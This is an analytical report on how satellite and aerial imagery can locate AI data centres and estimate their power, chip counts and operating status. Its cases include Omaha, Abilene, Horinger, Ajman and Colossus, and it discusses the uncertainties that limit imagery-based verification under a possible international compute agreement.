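An inspectorate could manage the labour of searching images of the whole of China for large new buildings. The country covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, roughly 5,000 times the area of Madison County, Mississippi. If an analyst needed an hour to search each county-sized area, the whole country would take 5,000 hours, about three years' work for one person. The hour is only a guess, and the search would need repeating as construction went on. Sorting the results would be harder, because the analyst would have a very long list of construction sites and, unlike Epoch AI in Mississippi, no company name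 to help sort them.

Knowing where data centres are practical could shorten the list. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) groups known sites into hexagons of roughly 1,800 square kilometres each at its main scale. It classifies 40 hexagons as hyperscale regions, 151 as regions with other data centres, and three as uncertain. The 40 hyperscale hexagons cover less than 1% of the country, and an analyst looking for an ordinary commercial data centre should start there. But the classification is based on publicly known sites, so it can't show where someone would build to avoid attention.

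Outside analysts have found large secret projects before. Carnegie Corporation of New York recounts that in July 2021 one publicly revealed a field of missile silos under construction near Hami, in western China, which the Chinese government had not announced. This is encouraging, but a data hall would be harder to recognise. Many civilian buildings look much like one, whereas few civilian projects resemble a silo field, which repeats a distinctive pattern over a huge area of desert.

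### Automated detection

A computer could examine far more images than a team of analysts. FAS wrote that automated detection of data centres remained "primarily conceptual", because it would need a large set of training images and a way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Researchers have since made progress on the training images.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seven pretrained image models can distinguish types of infrastructure in satellite images. Its 18,756 images cover sites on seven continents and use free Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical data at 10 m resolution. Each image covers 600 by 600 m and is centred on a known facility. The labels come from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. The training and test images come from separate blocks of 200 by 200 km, so that a model can't succeed by memorising a neighbourhood.

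The best model was DINOv3, which had learned from 1.7 billion ordinary pictures from the web before the researchers trained it further on their satellite images. It scored 77.6% on data centres, behind only airports and train stations. The next three models scored between 67.7% and 71.4%. These are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of a model's flags that are correct:

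F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

If its precision and sensitivity were equal, DINOv3 would have missed about 22% of the data centres. The same F1 score is also possible with a sensitivity as low as 63% and no false alarms, or with a higher sensitivity and more false alarms.

This is an impressive result for free images in which a cooling fan is smaller than a pixel, but the task was much easier than searching for undeclared sites. Every image was centred on a facility that had already been located. The possible answers included power plants, solar farms and wastewater plants, but not warehouses or factories, the buildings most likely to cause confusion. The labels came from a public map, which would not include a site that had stayed secret.

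The scores for the two main types of substation were much lower, at 39% or less even for the best model. The models had to distinguish transmission substations from distribution substations, which look nearly identical at 10 m, and the labels were often ambiguous. The low scores therefore don't rule out using free imagery to detect a substation of either type, which is one of the three identifying features.

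Joshua Clymer's earlier classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but none of the four smaller ones. This suggests that models can recognise large sites well, but it doesn't show how well they would distinguish them from all the other buildings in a country.

Another approach is to have a model look for the parts of a facility, much as Epoch AI's analysts do. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tested this on 800 images of six types of industrial facility in the United States, India and China. Different types often share parts, so the model has to recognise a combination. Image models usually shrink a large picture before processing it, which can make parts too small to recognise. In one example, shrinking a 4,096-pixel-wide picture of a coal power plant reduced the chimney to 14 pixels. *Aperture* instead zooms in until each part is at a suitable scale,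 asks a general-purpose AI model whether the part is visible, and averages the answers. It beat the best previous method that needed no training by more than ten percentage points on F1.

Something similar might work for data centres, with separate questions about the hall, the chillers, the generators and the substation. The researchers also found that the model's own confidence ratings were useless. Google's Gemma model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 98.7% of 35,200 answers, and its average confidence was almost the same whether it marked a part as present or absent. *Aperture* therefore compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no". A reliable measure of confidence would matter in a large search, because inspectors can't visit every flagged site and need to put the most likely ones first.

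Computers can also compare images over time to find new construction. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used Sentinel-2 images of known sites and could detect the start of construction at 19 of them. Fourteen sites lost substantial vegetation. The losses were clearest at sites that had replaced forest, but only three sites had done so. A search based mainly on vegetation loss would work less well in a desert or on land that was already built up. Vantor (2026) offers automated construction monitoring, but the customer has to choose the sites first.

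### The base-rate problem

As the earlier example of 100,000 buildings showed, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections in a search for something rare. Suppose an inspectorate checks a million large buildings, 100 of which are hidden AI data centres, using a detector that again has 90% sensitivity and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. These figures are illustrative, and no published detector has shown such performance in an open search. The detector would find 90 of the hidden sites but also flag 9,999 other buildings (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

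For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one building in 11,000. Guthrie and colleagues' test set was too small to show whether a model met that standard. It contained about 2,700 images across the ten facility types they report, so a detector with that false-alarm rate would most likely raise no false alarms on it, and so would one with a rate several times higher. Testing a detector for an open search would require tens of thousands of ordinary buildings, including many cryptocurrency mines and factories.

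An inspectorate could reduce the false alarms by examining each flagged building again in a sharper image, or by using a cue to choose which buildings to check. The table compares these options, assuming that the second look also has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that the cue narrows the search to 20,000 buildings containing 80 of the 100 hidden sites.

| Search | Hidden sites found | False alarms | Hidden sites missed |
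|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over all buildings | 90 | 9,999 | 10 |
| One pass, then a second look at each flag | 81 | 100 | 19 |
| Cue first, then one pass | 72 | 199 | 28 |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but adds nine misses. It would also be fairly cheap, at about $3.8 million if each of the 10,089 flags needed its own image at the earlier price of $375. But these error counts assume that the two looks make unrelated mistakes, which is too optimistic. A cryptocurrency mine that resembles a data centre in a coarse image may resemble one even more closely in a sharp image. If a tenth of the original false alarms were buildings of that kind, about 1,000 of them would remain after the second look.

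The cue also leaves a manageable list, but it excludes the 20 hidden sites outside the chosen area from the detector's search. The whole search therefore finds only 72% of the hidden sites, so an inspectorate that reported only the detector's 90% sensitivity would overstate its chances.

Automated searches for other things have run into the same difficulty. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used satellite images to map solar farms and wind turbines around the world. The paper notes that removing false alarms from such maps takes considerable labour, and it describes a separate model built to help. Solar farms and turbines are far more numerous than undeclared data centres would be, and they look more distinctive.

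Searches for industrial animal farms have gone better. Faunalytics' *Using Satellite Imagery To Spot Industrial Animal Farms* describes a model that found 89% of the farms in the countries where the researchers had trained it, and 91% of its flags were correct. That precision is consistent with the calculation above because industrial farms are common and their long, narrow barns are easy to distinguish from most other buildings. When the researchers moved to other countries, they used high ammonia pollution, a sign of intensive farming, as a cue for where to concentrate the search, which made each flag more likely to be correct.

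There may be equivalent cues for data centres. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum proposal modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering (AML) software, would combine building permits, electricity use, water use, job advertisements and satellite images, and flag places where several of them changed at once. The proposal has no test results, and its suggested sources for permits, electricity and water are American public records. Satellite images of heat or new construction are available for most countries, but a government that wanted to hide a data centre could stop publishing the other data.

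## Estimating power and chips from the outside

Once analysts have found a data centre, they can estimate its size from the cooling equipment, because a hall with more chips needs more cooling. Epoch AI counts the cooling units to estimate IT power, then the number of chips, and finally H100 equivalents (H100e). Only the first few numbers in these calculations come from the image, and the rest come from product specifications, sales data and assumptions.

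### From fans to megawatts

The first step is to estimate how much heat one cooling unit can remove. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends strongly on features an analyst can see from above: the number of fans, their diameter, and the unit's floor space. It has one model for air-cooled chillers, based on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers. The two types need separate models because a cooling tower removes a lot of heat by evaporating some of its water, while an air-cooled chiller blows air over a coil filled with refrigerant.

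Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling units also have to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The total cooling capacity should therefore be between the IT power and the total facility power.

Analysts normally assume a value for peak PUE. Epoch AI's default values, 1.2 and 1.4, draw on published averages, including 1.44 for data centres of at least 30 MW and 1.09 for Google's in 2025. Peak PUE is likely to be slightly higher than these averages because cooling demand is highest on hot days. The assumed value matters most when an analyst estimates IT power from the power supply instead of the cooling. A site with a 300 MW grid connection would have 250 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, but only 214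 MW at 1.4.

### Seven towers in Omaha

Google's data centre in Omaha is a good test of the first step. In an aerial picture of one building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document gives the capacity in a different form, as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Under the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

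144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The estimate, which began with counting and measuring fans in the picture, was within 1% of this figure. This shows that the model can work very well for cooling capacity.

Cooling capacity is much weaker evidence about the computers inside. If the peak PUE is 1.2, the cooling overhead has to be between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling would suggest roughly 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists each building at only 79 MW. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference on either page. Google may have installed much more cooling than the computers need, or Epoch AI may have had other evidence for the lower figure. An analyst with only the picture and the formula would have estimated more than twice Epoch AI's figure for IT power.

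### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives several error figures for the model, and they measure different things.

The widest uncertainty comes from the product specifications. A unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which it runs. A chiller, for example, removes less heat on a hot day because the outside air is closer to the temperature of the refrigerant. A picture of the chiller doesn't show which conditions it was designed for.

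Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had a reference value, such as an IT power estimate based on a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggested that 80% of its IT power estimates would be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

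These figures probably overstate how accurate the model would be on new cases, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the adjustment, which also drew on theoretical considerations. The reference values can also be wrong, since some are estimates themselves.

The sites with reference values may also be unusually easy to estimate. Somebody has published a permit, a chip count or a power figure for each of them, and many probably use common American designs. A better test would be to record estimates for a new group of sites, preferably in several countries, and compare them with documents published later. Until someone does this, 1.4 is a reasonable working figure for the error at well-documented sites, and the error for a secretive owner's site could easily be larger.

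The factor of 1.4 covers only 80% of cases. For a reading of 100 MW, the true value would fall outside the range of about 71 to 140 MW one time in five.

### Mistaking one cooler for another

Misidentifying the equipment can make the error much worse. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the cooling tower model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Both types of equipment have fans on top, but the condensers use air instead of evaporating water.

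Epoch AI could tell something was wrong because the estimate was absurd. A smaller mistake of the same kind would be harder to notice. If an analyst misidentified only a few of the units at a site, the total might be 50% too high and still look plausible for the building.

Confusing cooling towers with air-cooled chillers is more likely at sites that have both, such as xAI's Colossus in Memphis. FAS distinguishes them by their fans, since each tower has a few large ones and each chiller has many small ones. An image too coarse to show the small fans would make the mistake more likely, and so would an unfamiliar design. A company could also use equipment that the model doesn't cover. For example, the model doesn't currently cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

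### Checking one estimate against another

An analyst can catch some of these errors by estimating the same site's power in several ways. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power capacity. Some were reported directly, and others came from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

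The highest of the six estimates is 37% above the lowest, which is close agreement for methods this different. If the cooling model had made a mistake as large as the one at Fairwater, comparing it with the other sources would have revealed the error. But Abilene is one of the best-documented AI data centres in the world. Its developer, Crusoe, published information about the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in an impact report. An inspectorate that suspected the owner of a false declaration couldn't use the owner's figures as a check, so it would have fewer than six sources.

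Colossus had a narrower set of sources. According to FAS, Epoch AI calculated its power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. FAS considers these consistent, but the range is so wide that a published figure of 220 or 480 MW would also have fit.

Substations gave a better estimate in this case. The Memphis utility had said that one substation at the site would supply 150 MW. Another looked about the same size in the satellite image, so FAS inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's May 2025 announcement broadly confirmed this. xAI had requested another 150 MW, and a substation was under construction to provide it. The first substation was supplying 142 MW, slightly less than planned.

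This method is useful when a substation of known capacity stands beside an unknown one. Without the utility's label, FAS could have seen that the two substations were similar in size but would have had no capacity figure for either. A substation's capacity is also only an upper limit on the power the grid can deliver through it, and it excludes power from on-site turbines.

### From megawatts to chips

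If analysts know how many chips a site has, they can calculate its IT power directly:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips. It trusts this method more than the cooling model, but the number of chips is usually unknown. For most sites, therefore, the calculation has to run the other way:

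Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculates this overhead from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined value of 1.74 for both overheads, based on one of Nvidia's server designs.

An H100 draws 700 W. With the combined value of 1.74, each chip needs about 1.22 kW of IT power, so a 100 MW site could hold about 82,000 of them. This is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s. The simpler rule of 10 MW for 10,000 H100e would give 100,000 chips, about a fifth more. That rule is accurate enough for deciding which sites to examine further, but not for checking a declaration.

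The last step is to convert the chips into H100e, using the peak 8-bit speed on each chip's data sheet. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the listed speed by letting a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves the advertised speed because, as far as it knows, most large training runs don't use sparsity. A party that used the advertised speed for its own chips and the halved speed for the H100 would accidentally declare twice the compute it has.

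Chip names cause similar errors. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72. Epoch AI finds that industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Reading the phrase as 50,000 superchips would double the count, and reading it as 50,000 servers would multiply it by 72.

The largest unknown is usually the type of chip. Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into use about one quarter after its sale. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft data centre that was running by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs for a Google site that started in the first quarter of 2026.

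Using data on who owns chips to estimate what a data centre contains can be circular. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so it can't use them to work out what those data centres contain. Epoch AI says it uses only ownership data that is independent of its data centre analysis.

The table lists where the inputs come from.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of cooling units and fans, size of fans | Seen in the image |
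| Type of cooling unit | Judged from the image |
| Heat that each unit can remove | Model fitted to product specifications |
| Cooling overhead and peak PUE | Assumed, unless there is better evidence |
| Type of chip | Inferred from the owner and the opening date |
| Power and speed of each chip | Data sheets |
| Server and IT overheads | Data sheets, a reference design and expert advice |

An image helps a little in identifying the type of chip, because it can show roughly when a building was finished. But the method also requires knowing who owns the site and what the owner has bought, and the analyst may know neither if the site is undeclared. Smuggled chips wouldn't appear under the right owner in the sales data, and a state could install chips that are older or newer than the building.

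### Compute per megawatt

A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than a wrong estimate of the power. Epoch AI puts Google's Omaha site at 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. Its *Huawei Horinger* entry, for a Chinese site that uses Huawei's Ascend chips, gives 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* entry gives 151,000 H100e on 133 MW, or about 1,140 per megawatt.

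A hall with 170 MW of IT power would hold 81,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, about 143,000 at Omaha's, and about 193,000 at Eagle Mountain's. An analyst who estimates the power correctly could therefore still be wrong about the compute by a factor of more than two.

The share of racks that contain chips is also uncertain. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' chip capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the wider Horinger New Area. An ordinary satellite image couldn't show whether the rate in Huawei's own halls was 50% or 100%.

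Wasil and colleagues were more hopeful about this kind of conversion in 2024. They expected that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data centre should be enough to estimate how many operations the site had performed. That could work where inspectors know which chips are there. Without that information, even an exact electricity meter reading would leave the factor of two between Horinger and Eagle Mountain.

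Omaha also shows how quickly the ratio of compute to power can change. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to every building there, including two that Google hasn't started, but the estimated compute varies widely between buildings.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | About 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | About 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | About 1,400 |
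| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | About 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | About 5,100 |

If the projections are right, the fifth building will have ten times the compute of the first on the same power. Between the first and third buildings, compute per megawatt rose by a factor of almost 2.8 in a little over two years, or about 1.6 times a year. Scher and Thiergart give the same rate for AI chips in general, but the two figures aren't independent, because both come from Epoch AI. Nobody has counted the chips in Omaha for the table. Epoch AI instead applied what it knows about Google's chips to buildings that it estimates have equal power.

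The ratio can also fall. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100e on 351 MW by early 2028, which would lower its ratio from about 480 to 400 H100e per megawatt. The main cause is one planned building that would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, even though Huawei intends to fill it with its newer Ascend 950 chips. American export controls restrict China's access to the most efficient chips, so a rule based on Google's or Nvidia's progress could greatly overestimate the compute at a Chinese site, or underestimate it if the site had obtained Nvidia chips illegally.

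Where compute per watt does rise, methods that depend on power become less useful each year. A 10 MW site is at the limit of reliable satellite detection, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If compute per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 a year, such a site's capacity will grow from 10,000 H100e to about 41,000 after three years and 105,000 after five, without the building becoming any easier to find.

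### Room for extra chips at a declared site

The same errors limit what an image can show about a declared site. In their draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues expect satellite and aerial surveillance to detect "major discrepancies" between declared and actual infrastructure, though less precisely than an inspection would. Epoch AI's error figures give an idea of how large a discrepancy has to be for images to reveal it.

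Suppose a party declares 100 MW of IT power and an analyst also estimates 100 MW. The estimate is equally compatible with a true value of 140 MW. At 1.2 kW per chip, the extra 40 MW could power about 33,000 H100s. It could support 56,000 H100e with the chips Epoch AI assumes for Omaha's third building, and about 200,000 H100e with those projected for the fifth. The same 40 MW error could therefore hide about six times as much compute in 2028 as with H100s.

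An inspectorate would also have to decide how high a reading must be to justify an accusation. If it challenged a party whenever the reading was more than 1.4 times the declared power, about one honest declaration in ten would trigger a challenge, assuming Epoch AI's estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low.

The rule would still miss a lot of cheating. A party that declared 100 MW and built 140 MW would have about an even chance of escaping a challenge. The inspectorate would have a 90% chance of noticing only if the party built at least about 196 MW (100 × 1.4 × 1.4). A lower threshold would catch smaller violations but produce more false alarms.

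Comparing totals across sites could help, because many of the errors at different sites would cancel out if they were independent. If the errors are also normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.4 at the 80% level corresponds to a typical error of about 26% at one site, but only about 5% in the average over 25 sites of similar size. A state that added 40% at all 25 sites would then stand out clearly.

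Errors in the estimates for different sites probably aren't independent, because companies reuse their designs. If an analyst misjudged how much spare cooling a company installs, the same mistake would affect every site with that design. Inspecting one of these sites and correcting the model would improve the estimates for all the others, unless the company had built that site differently to mislead inspectors.

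These estimates assume that extra chips come with extra cooling outside. An owner with spare cooling wouldn't need to add any, and the Omaha figures suggest that the spare capacity might be considerable. If the seven towers there can really remove about 210 MW of heat from a building with 79 MW of IT power, the owner could double the number of chips without adding a tower, provided it had the electricity to run them.

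An owner could also add compute without using more power by replacing old chips with new ones. By Epoch AI's figures, a 79 MW hall holds 40,000 H100e with the chips used in Omaha's first building and 111,000 with those used in the third. A party could declare the first number, install the newer chips, and have 71,000 undeclared H100e even though the power reading was exactly right. To prevent this, an agreement would have to require parties to declare chip type as well as power, and give inspectors a way to check the chips on site.

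Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so filling 40 MW with hidden chips would cost about $1 billion. A purchase of that size might show up in financial or customs records even if the building looked the same.

### What sceptics said about images

The AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised several of these problems before Epoch AI published its database. According to FAS, they argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number and type of chips and the power consumption were all difficult to extract.

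FAS agrees that satellites can't observe GPUs or other indoor hardware, but says images are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for making broad estimates of capacity. It treats results like Epoch AI's as approximations of what a site could use, rather than measurements of what it does use.

By August 2026, Epoch AI had published estimates of IT power and compute for 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. That is many more sites than the sceptics' account might suggest, and it shows that outsiders can produce useful estimates for a large part of the industry. On power capacity, the evidence now favours the more optimistic view, at least where the cooling equipment is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly.

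Heim and Pilz's objection holds up better for chips. Epoch AI infers the chip type from sales and ownership data rather than from the images, and its estimate of the number of chips depends on that inference. Even at Horinger, in a country where outsiders have access to fewer documents, the estimates also draw on company disclosures and a reported occupancy rate. The 75 estimates alone can't settle the question, because at most sites nobody outside the company knows the true number of chips.

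## Checking whether a site is running and matches what was declared

A capacity estimate describes what a site could run. Analysts can also use dated images to check an owner's claims about when a building was finished and whether it is in use. They have done this with free images at Ajman, repeated high-resolution satellite images at Horinger, and photographs from a specially arranged flight at Colossus.

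### Construction claims at Ajman

On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that its Ajman project had "broken ground". FAS judges the claim accurate, based on a Sentinel-2 image taken the day before. Almost any excavation counts as breaking ground, so an image with 10 m resolution was enough to confirm the claim.

Khazna's next claim matched the images much less closely. A press release on 21 April 2025 said the data centre's "steel structures" were complete. But in a Google Earth image from 3 April, the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and a large stretch of ground to the east was bare. FAS concludes that the steel could not have been finished.

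The April image was taken 18 days before the press release. The builders are very unlikely to have finished the foundations and put up the whole frame in that time, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how fast they could work. An image from 28 May, five weeks after the announcement, removes the need for that assumption. It shows a dark foundation layer with paler material over it, probably concrete slabs. Thin metal supports were going up on the foundations that summer. They were only nearing completion in an image from 22 August, when the eastern end of the main building still had none. If these supports were the steel structures, Khazna announced their completion at least four months early.

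FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have been referring to steel that a factory had finished making, or only to the part of the building that would open first. Khazna also said in its April update that an "initial project phase" would be complete in December 2026. The full plan was for 20 halls of 5 MW each, and it is unclear from that phrase how many the first phase includes. The images contradict the most natural reading of the press release, but they don't show that Khazna lied.

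The original opening date was also too optimistic. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be "operational by Q3 2025" and "completed within 15 months". Fifteen months from the announcement would have been January 2026, so the two statements agree only if Khazna was counting from about June 2024. The building was still far from finished at the end of the third quarter of 2025. An image from 13 November shows significant progress on the roof. The revised date of December 2026 is 26 months after the announcement, which is much closer to the industry's usual pace. FAS suggests that companies may focus more on marketing early in a project and give more realistic dates later.

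Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress. A state subject to a limit on AI compute would have a reason to understate it, and might describe a working hall as unfinished or empty. Images are good for exposing exaggeration, because missing steel is easy to see from above before the roof goes on. They are less useful against a claim that a finished building is empty, since the outside may look the same either way.

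An agreement could prevent some disputes by defining milestones that outsiders can see. FAS divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the hall, laying foundations, framing, roofing, cladding, installing cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. If a country declared that every column of the main hall was standing, that would be much easier to check than a declaration that the "steel structures" were complete. Commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring them into use, is the hardest stage to check because most of it happens indoors.

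### Signs of operation at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger has West, South and North zones, each with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* how they decided which buildings were for AI and which of those were running. The article condenses a longer Epoch AI report from 6 November.

They excluded the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers. In an image from 18 August 2026, one North building has three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone have many more units. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so the North buildings probably don't contain many of them. The cooling equipment in both zones had stayed the same for at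 least six months, which makes it less likely that the image was taken before the North buildings had all their towers.

That left four finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. The table follows Epoch AI's timeline for them. The last column gives the estimated IT power of all the buildings Epoch AI considered operational at the time.

| Date | What the images showed | Epoch AI's conclusion | IT power |
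|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 finished, with coloured motion artefacts on some cooling tower fans | Building 1 running | 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Apparent water vapour above some of Building 1's towers, none above Building 4, and a crane over Building 4 | Building 1 still running, Building 4 not yet at full capacity | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 finished, with motion artefacts on some fans and cars parked in front | Building 4 running | 87 MW |
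| 7 June 2026 | Building 2 finished, with construction equipment still around it | Building 2 not yet running | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 finished, with motion artefacts on some fans | Building 5 running | 170 MW |

Epoch AI expects Building 2 to start in December 2026. A local government announcement reported a "completion acceptance filing" for the building around 23 September, and Epoch AI assumes that installing the servers will take another three months. The estimate relies on the filing and this assumption because no image has yet shown the building in operation.

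The 170 MW figure estimates capacity, and the buildings may use much less on a given day. Cottier and Bye's cooling model gives 286 MW for all four buildings. Multiplying this by the reported rack occupancy of about 76% gives roughly the 216 MW that Epoch AI projects once Building 2 opens. By the same calculation, the three running buildings would have a capacity of about 224 MW if every rack were full.

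Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI also checked its estimate against the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Those figures make the estimated size of the campus more credible. But the capacity is the same whether the servers are busy or switched off, so it doesn't measure how much power the campus is using.

### How each sign can mislead

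Epoch AI's method requires a finished exterior before it counts a building as running, but the exterior can be finished long before the building starts running. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and most of the paving and landscaping around it was done by June. Epoch AI didn't count it as running until May 2026, so an analyst who assumed it started running when the structure was finished would have been almost 15 months too early.

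The coloured motion artefacts, which Cottier and Bye call "ghosts", are better evidence because they show that something is moving. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. The blades of a turning fan move in that time, so their coloured copies don't line up the way those of a stationary roof do. For example, a fan making one turn per second moves 36 degrees in a tenth of a second.

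A still image can therefore show that a fan is turning, though not how fast. A fan that looks stationary is weaker evidence that the site is idle. If a fan has eight identical blades and turns exactly one-eighth of a circle between the capture of one colour and the next, the blades line up again and the fan appears not to have moved. A busy building may also need only some of its fans in cool weather.

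A turning fan can also be a false sign of operation, since wind can turn an unpowered fan. Testing is a more serious problem, because before servers arrive, engineers often check a new hall's power and cooling systems with large electric heaters called load banks. The fans turn to remove the load banks' heat, just as they would for servers, even though the hall contains no chips.

Water vapour is evidence that a cooling tower is releasing heat. The air leaving the tower is warm and moist, and in cold weather the moisture condenses into a visible cloud. On a warm, dry day the same tower may produce no cloud. At Horinger, Epoch AI reports vapour only in early March, while its findings from May, June and August are based on the fans.

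The lack of vapour above Building 4 in March was more informative because there was vapour above Building 1, which is on the same campus and had the same weather. However, a lightly loaded building might still have released too little moisture to see, and load banks could also produce vapour.

Parked cars are the weakest sign. The cars in front of Building 4 could have belonged to operators, but equally to electricians installing servers or guards watching an empty hall. They add a little support to the fan evidence.

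Companies often start using a site before they finish building it, so cranes and construction equipment don't prove that a building is idle. At Colossus, FAS saw what were probably mobile containers, likely for storage or construction, on an unpaved lot next to a data centre that was already running. Epoch AI said only that Building 4 was not at full capacity in March 2026, but its timeline adds no power for the building until May. If a few of the building's rooms were in use in March, the total of 42 MW was too low.

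The signs are more convincing together, and Building 1 has the strongest evidence because Epoch AI saw different signs of operation on two dates almost nine months apart. Building 5, which accounts for 83 of the 170 MW, has the weakest evidence of the three, with motion artefacts on one date. The fans could have been turning during a test. The building was also still slightly unfinished on 12 May, 98 days before Epoch AI judged it to be running. That is just long enough to install the servers if the work took about three months, as Epoch AI allows for Building 2. A second image in winter, with vapour above the towers, would make the conclusion much safer.

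The starting dates affect the compute estimate too. Cottier and Bye assume Huawei's chips go into use four months after sale, so they use each building's starting date to infer which chips it probably contains. They assign a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips to the first building and only 910Cs to the later ones. Their total of 81,000 H100e has a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even if an analyst is certain that all three buildings are running, the upper estimate is almost four times the lower one.

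### How often a site is running

Each image also shows only one moment. If a building runs half the time and the images come at random, two images will both show it running one time in four. To be 95% confident that a building runs at least nine-tenths of the time, an analyst would need 29 independent images, all showing it in operation:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger, and no single building has close to 29 sightings. The images are good evidence that Huawei has started using the buildings, but poor evidence of how heavily it uses them. Most optical imaging satellites pass over a site at about the same time each day, so even a long series of images could miss activity at a site that ran mainly at night.

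A declaration should therefore define "operational". A building could count as operational when the first rack is switched on, when the owner finishes testing, or when it reaches full capacity, and these may be months apart. An owner could truthfully say that Building 4 was not fully operational in March 2026 even if part of it was in use then.

### Counting turbines at Colossus

The dispute at Colossus was about the number of gas turbines, so it was easier to check than Khazna's claim about steel. The aerial photographs showed 35 turbines, while the permits, according to FAS, were for 15.

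Gas turbines are fairly easy to recognise. FAS identifies them by their cylindrical exhaust stacks, square grey air filters and structures shaped like mushroom caps. The turbines stand in rows and face the same way. The backup generators at Colossus are smaller, pale boxes without these features. An analyst might confuse a few objects, but would be very unlikely to miscount by 20 turbines in a clear aerial photograph.

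FAS calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits. The photographs establish the count, but whether the turbines were legal also depends on what the permits said, when they applied and whether any exemption covered temporary equipment. An inspectorate would have to examine the documents and ask xAI and the local authorities to explain before deciding that the extra turbines were unlawful.

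The later check had a smaller margin for error. In July 2025 xAI received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October. FAS reasonably takes this as a sign that xAI was following the rules, but if the analyst had overlooked four turbines, the site would have been over the limit. The count also excludes any turbines xAI had installed outside Colossus.

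FAS attributes the removal of the extra turbines to public complaints. That may well be right, but the pictures can't show why the number fell. The site was also due to receive another 150 MW of grid power in the autumn, which would have reduced xAI's need for turbines even if nobody had complained.

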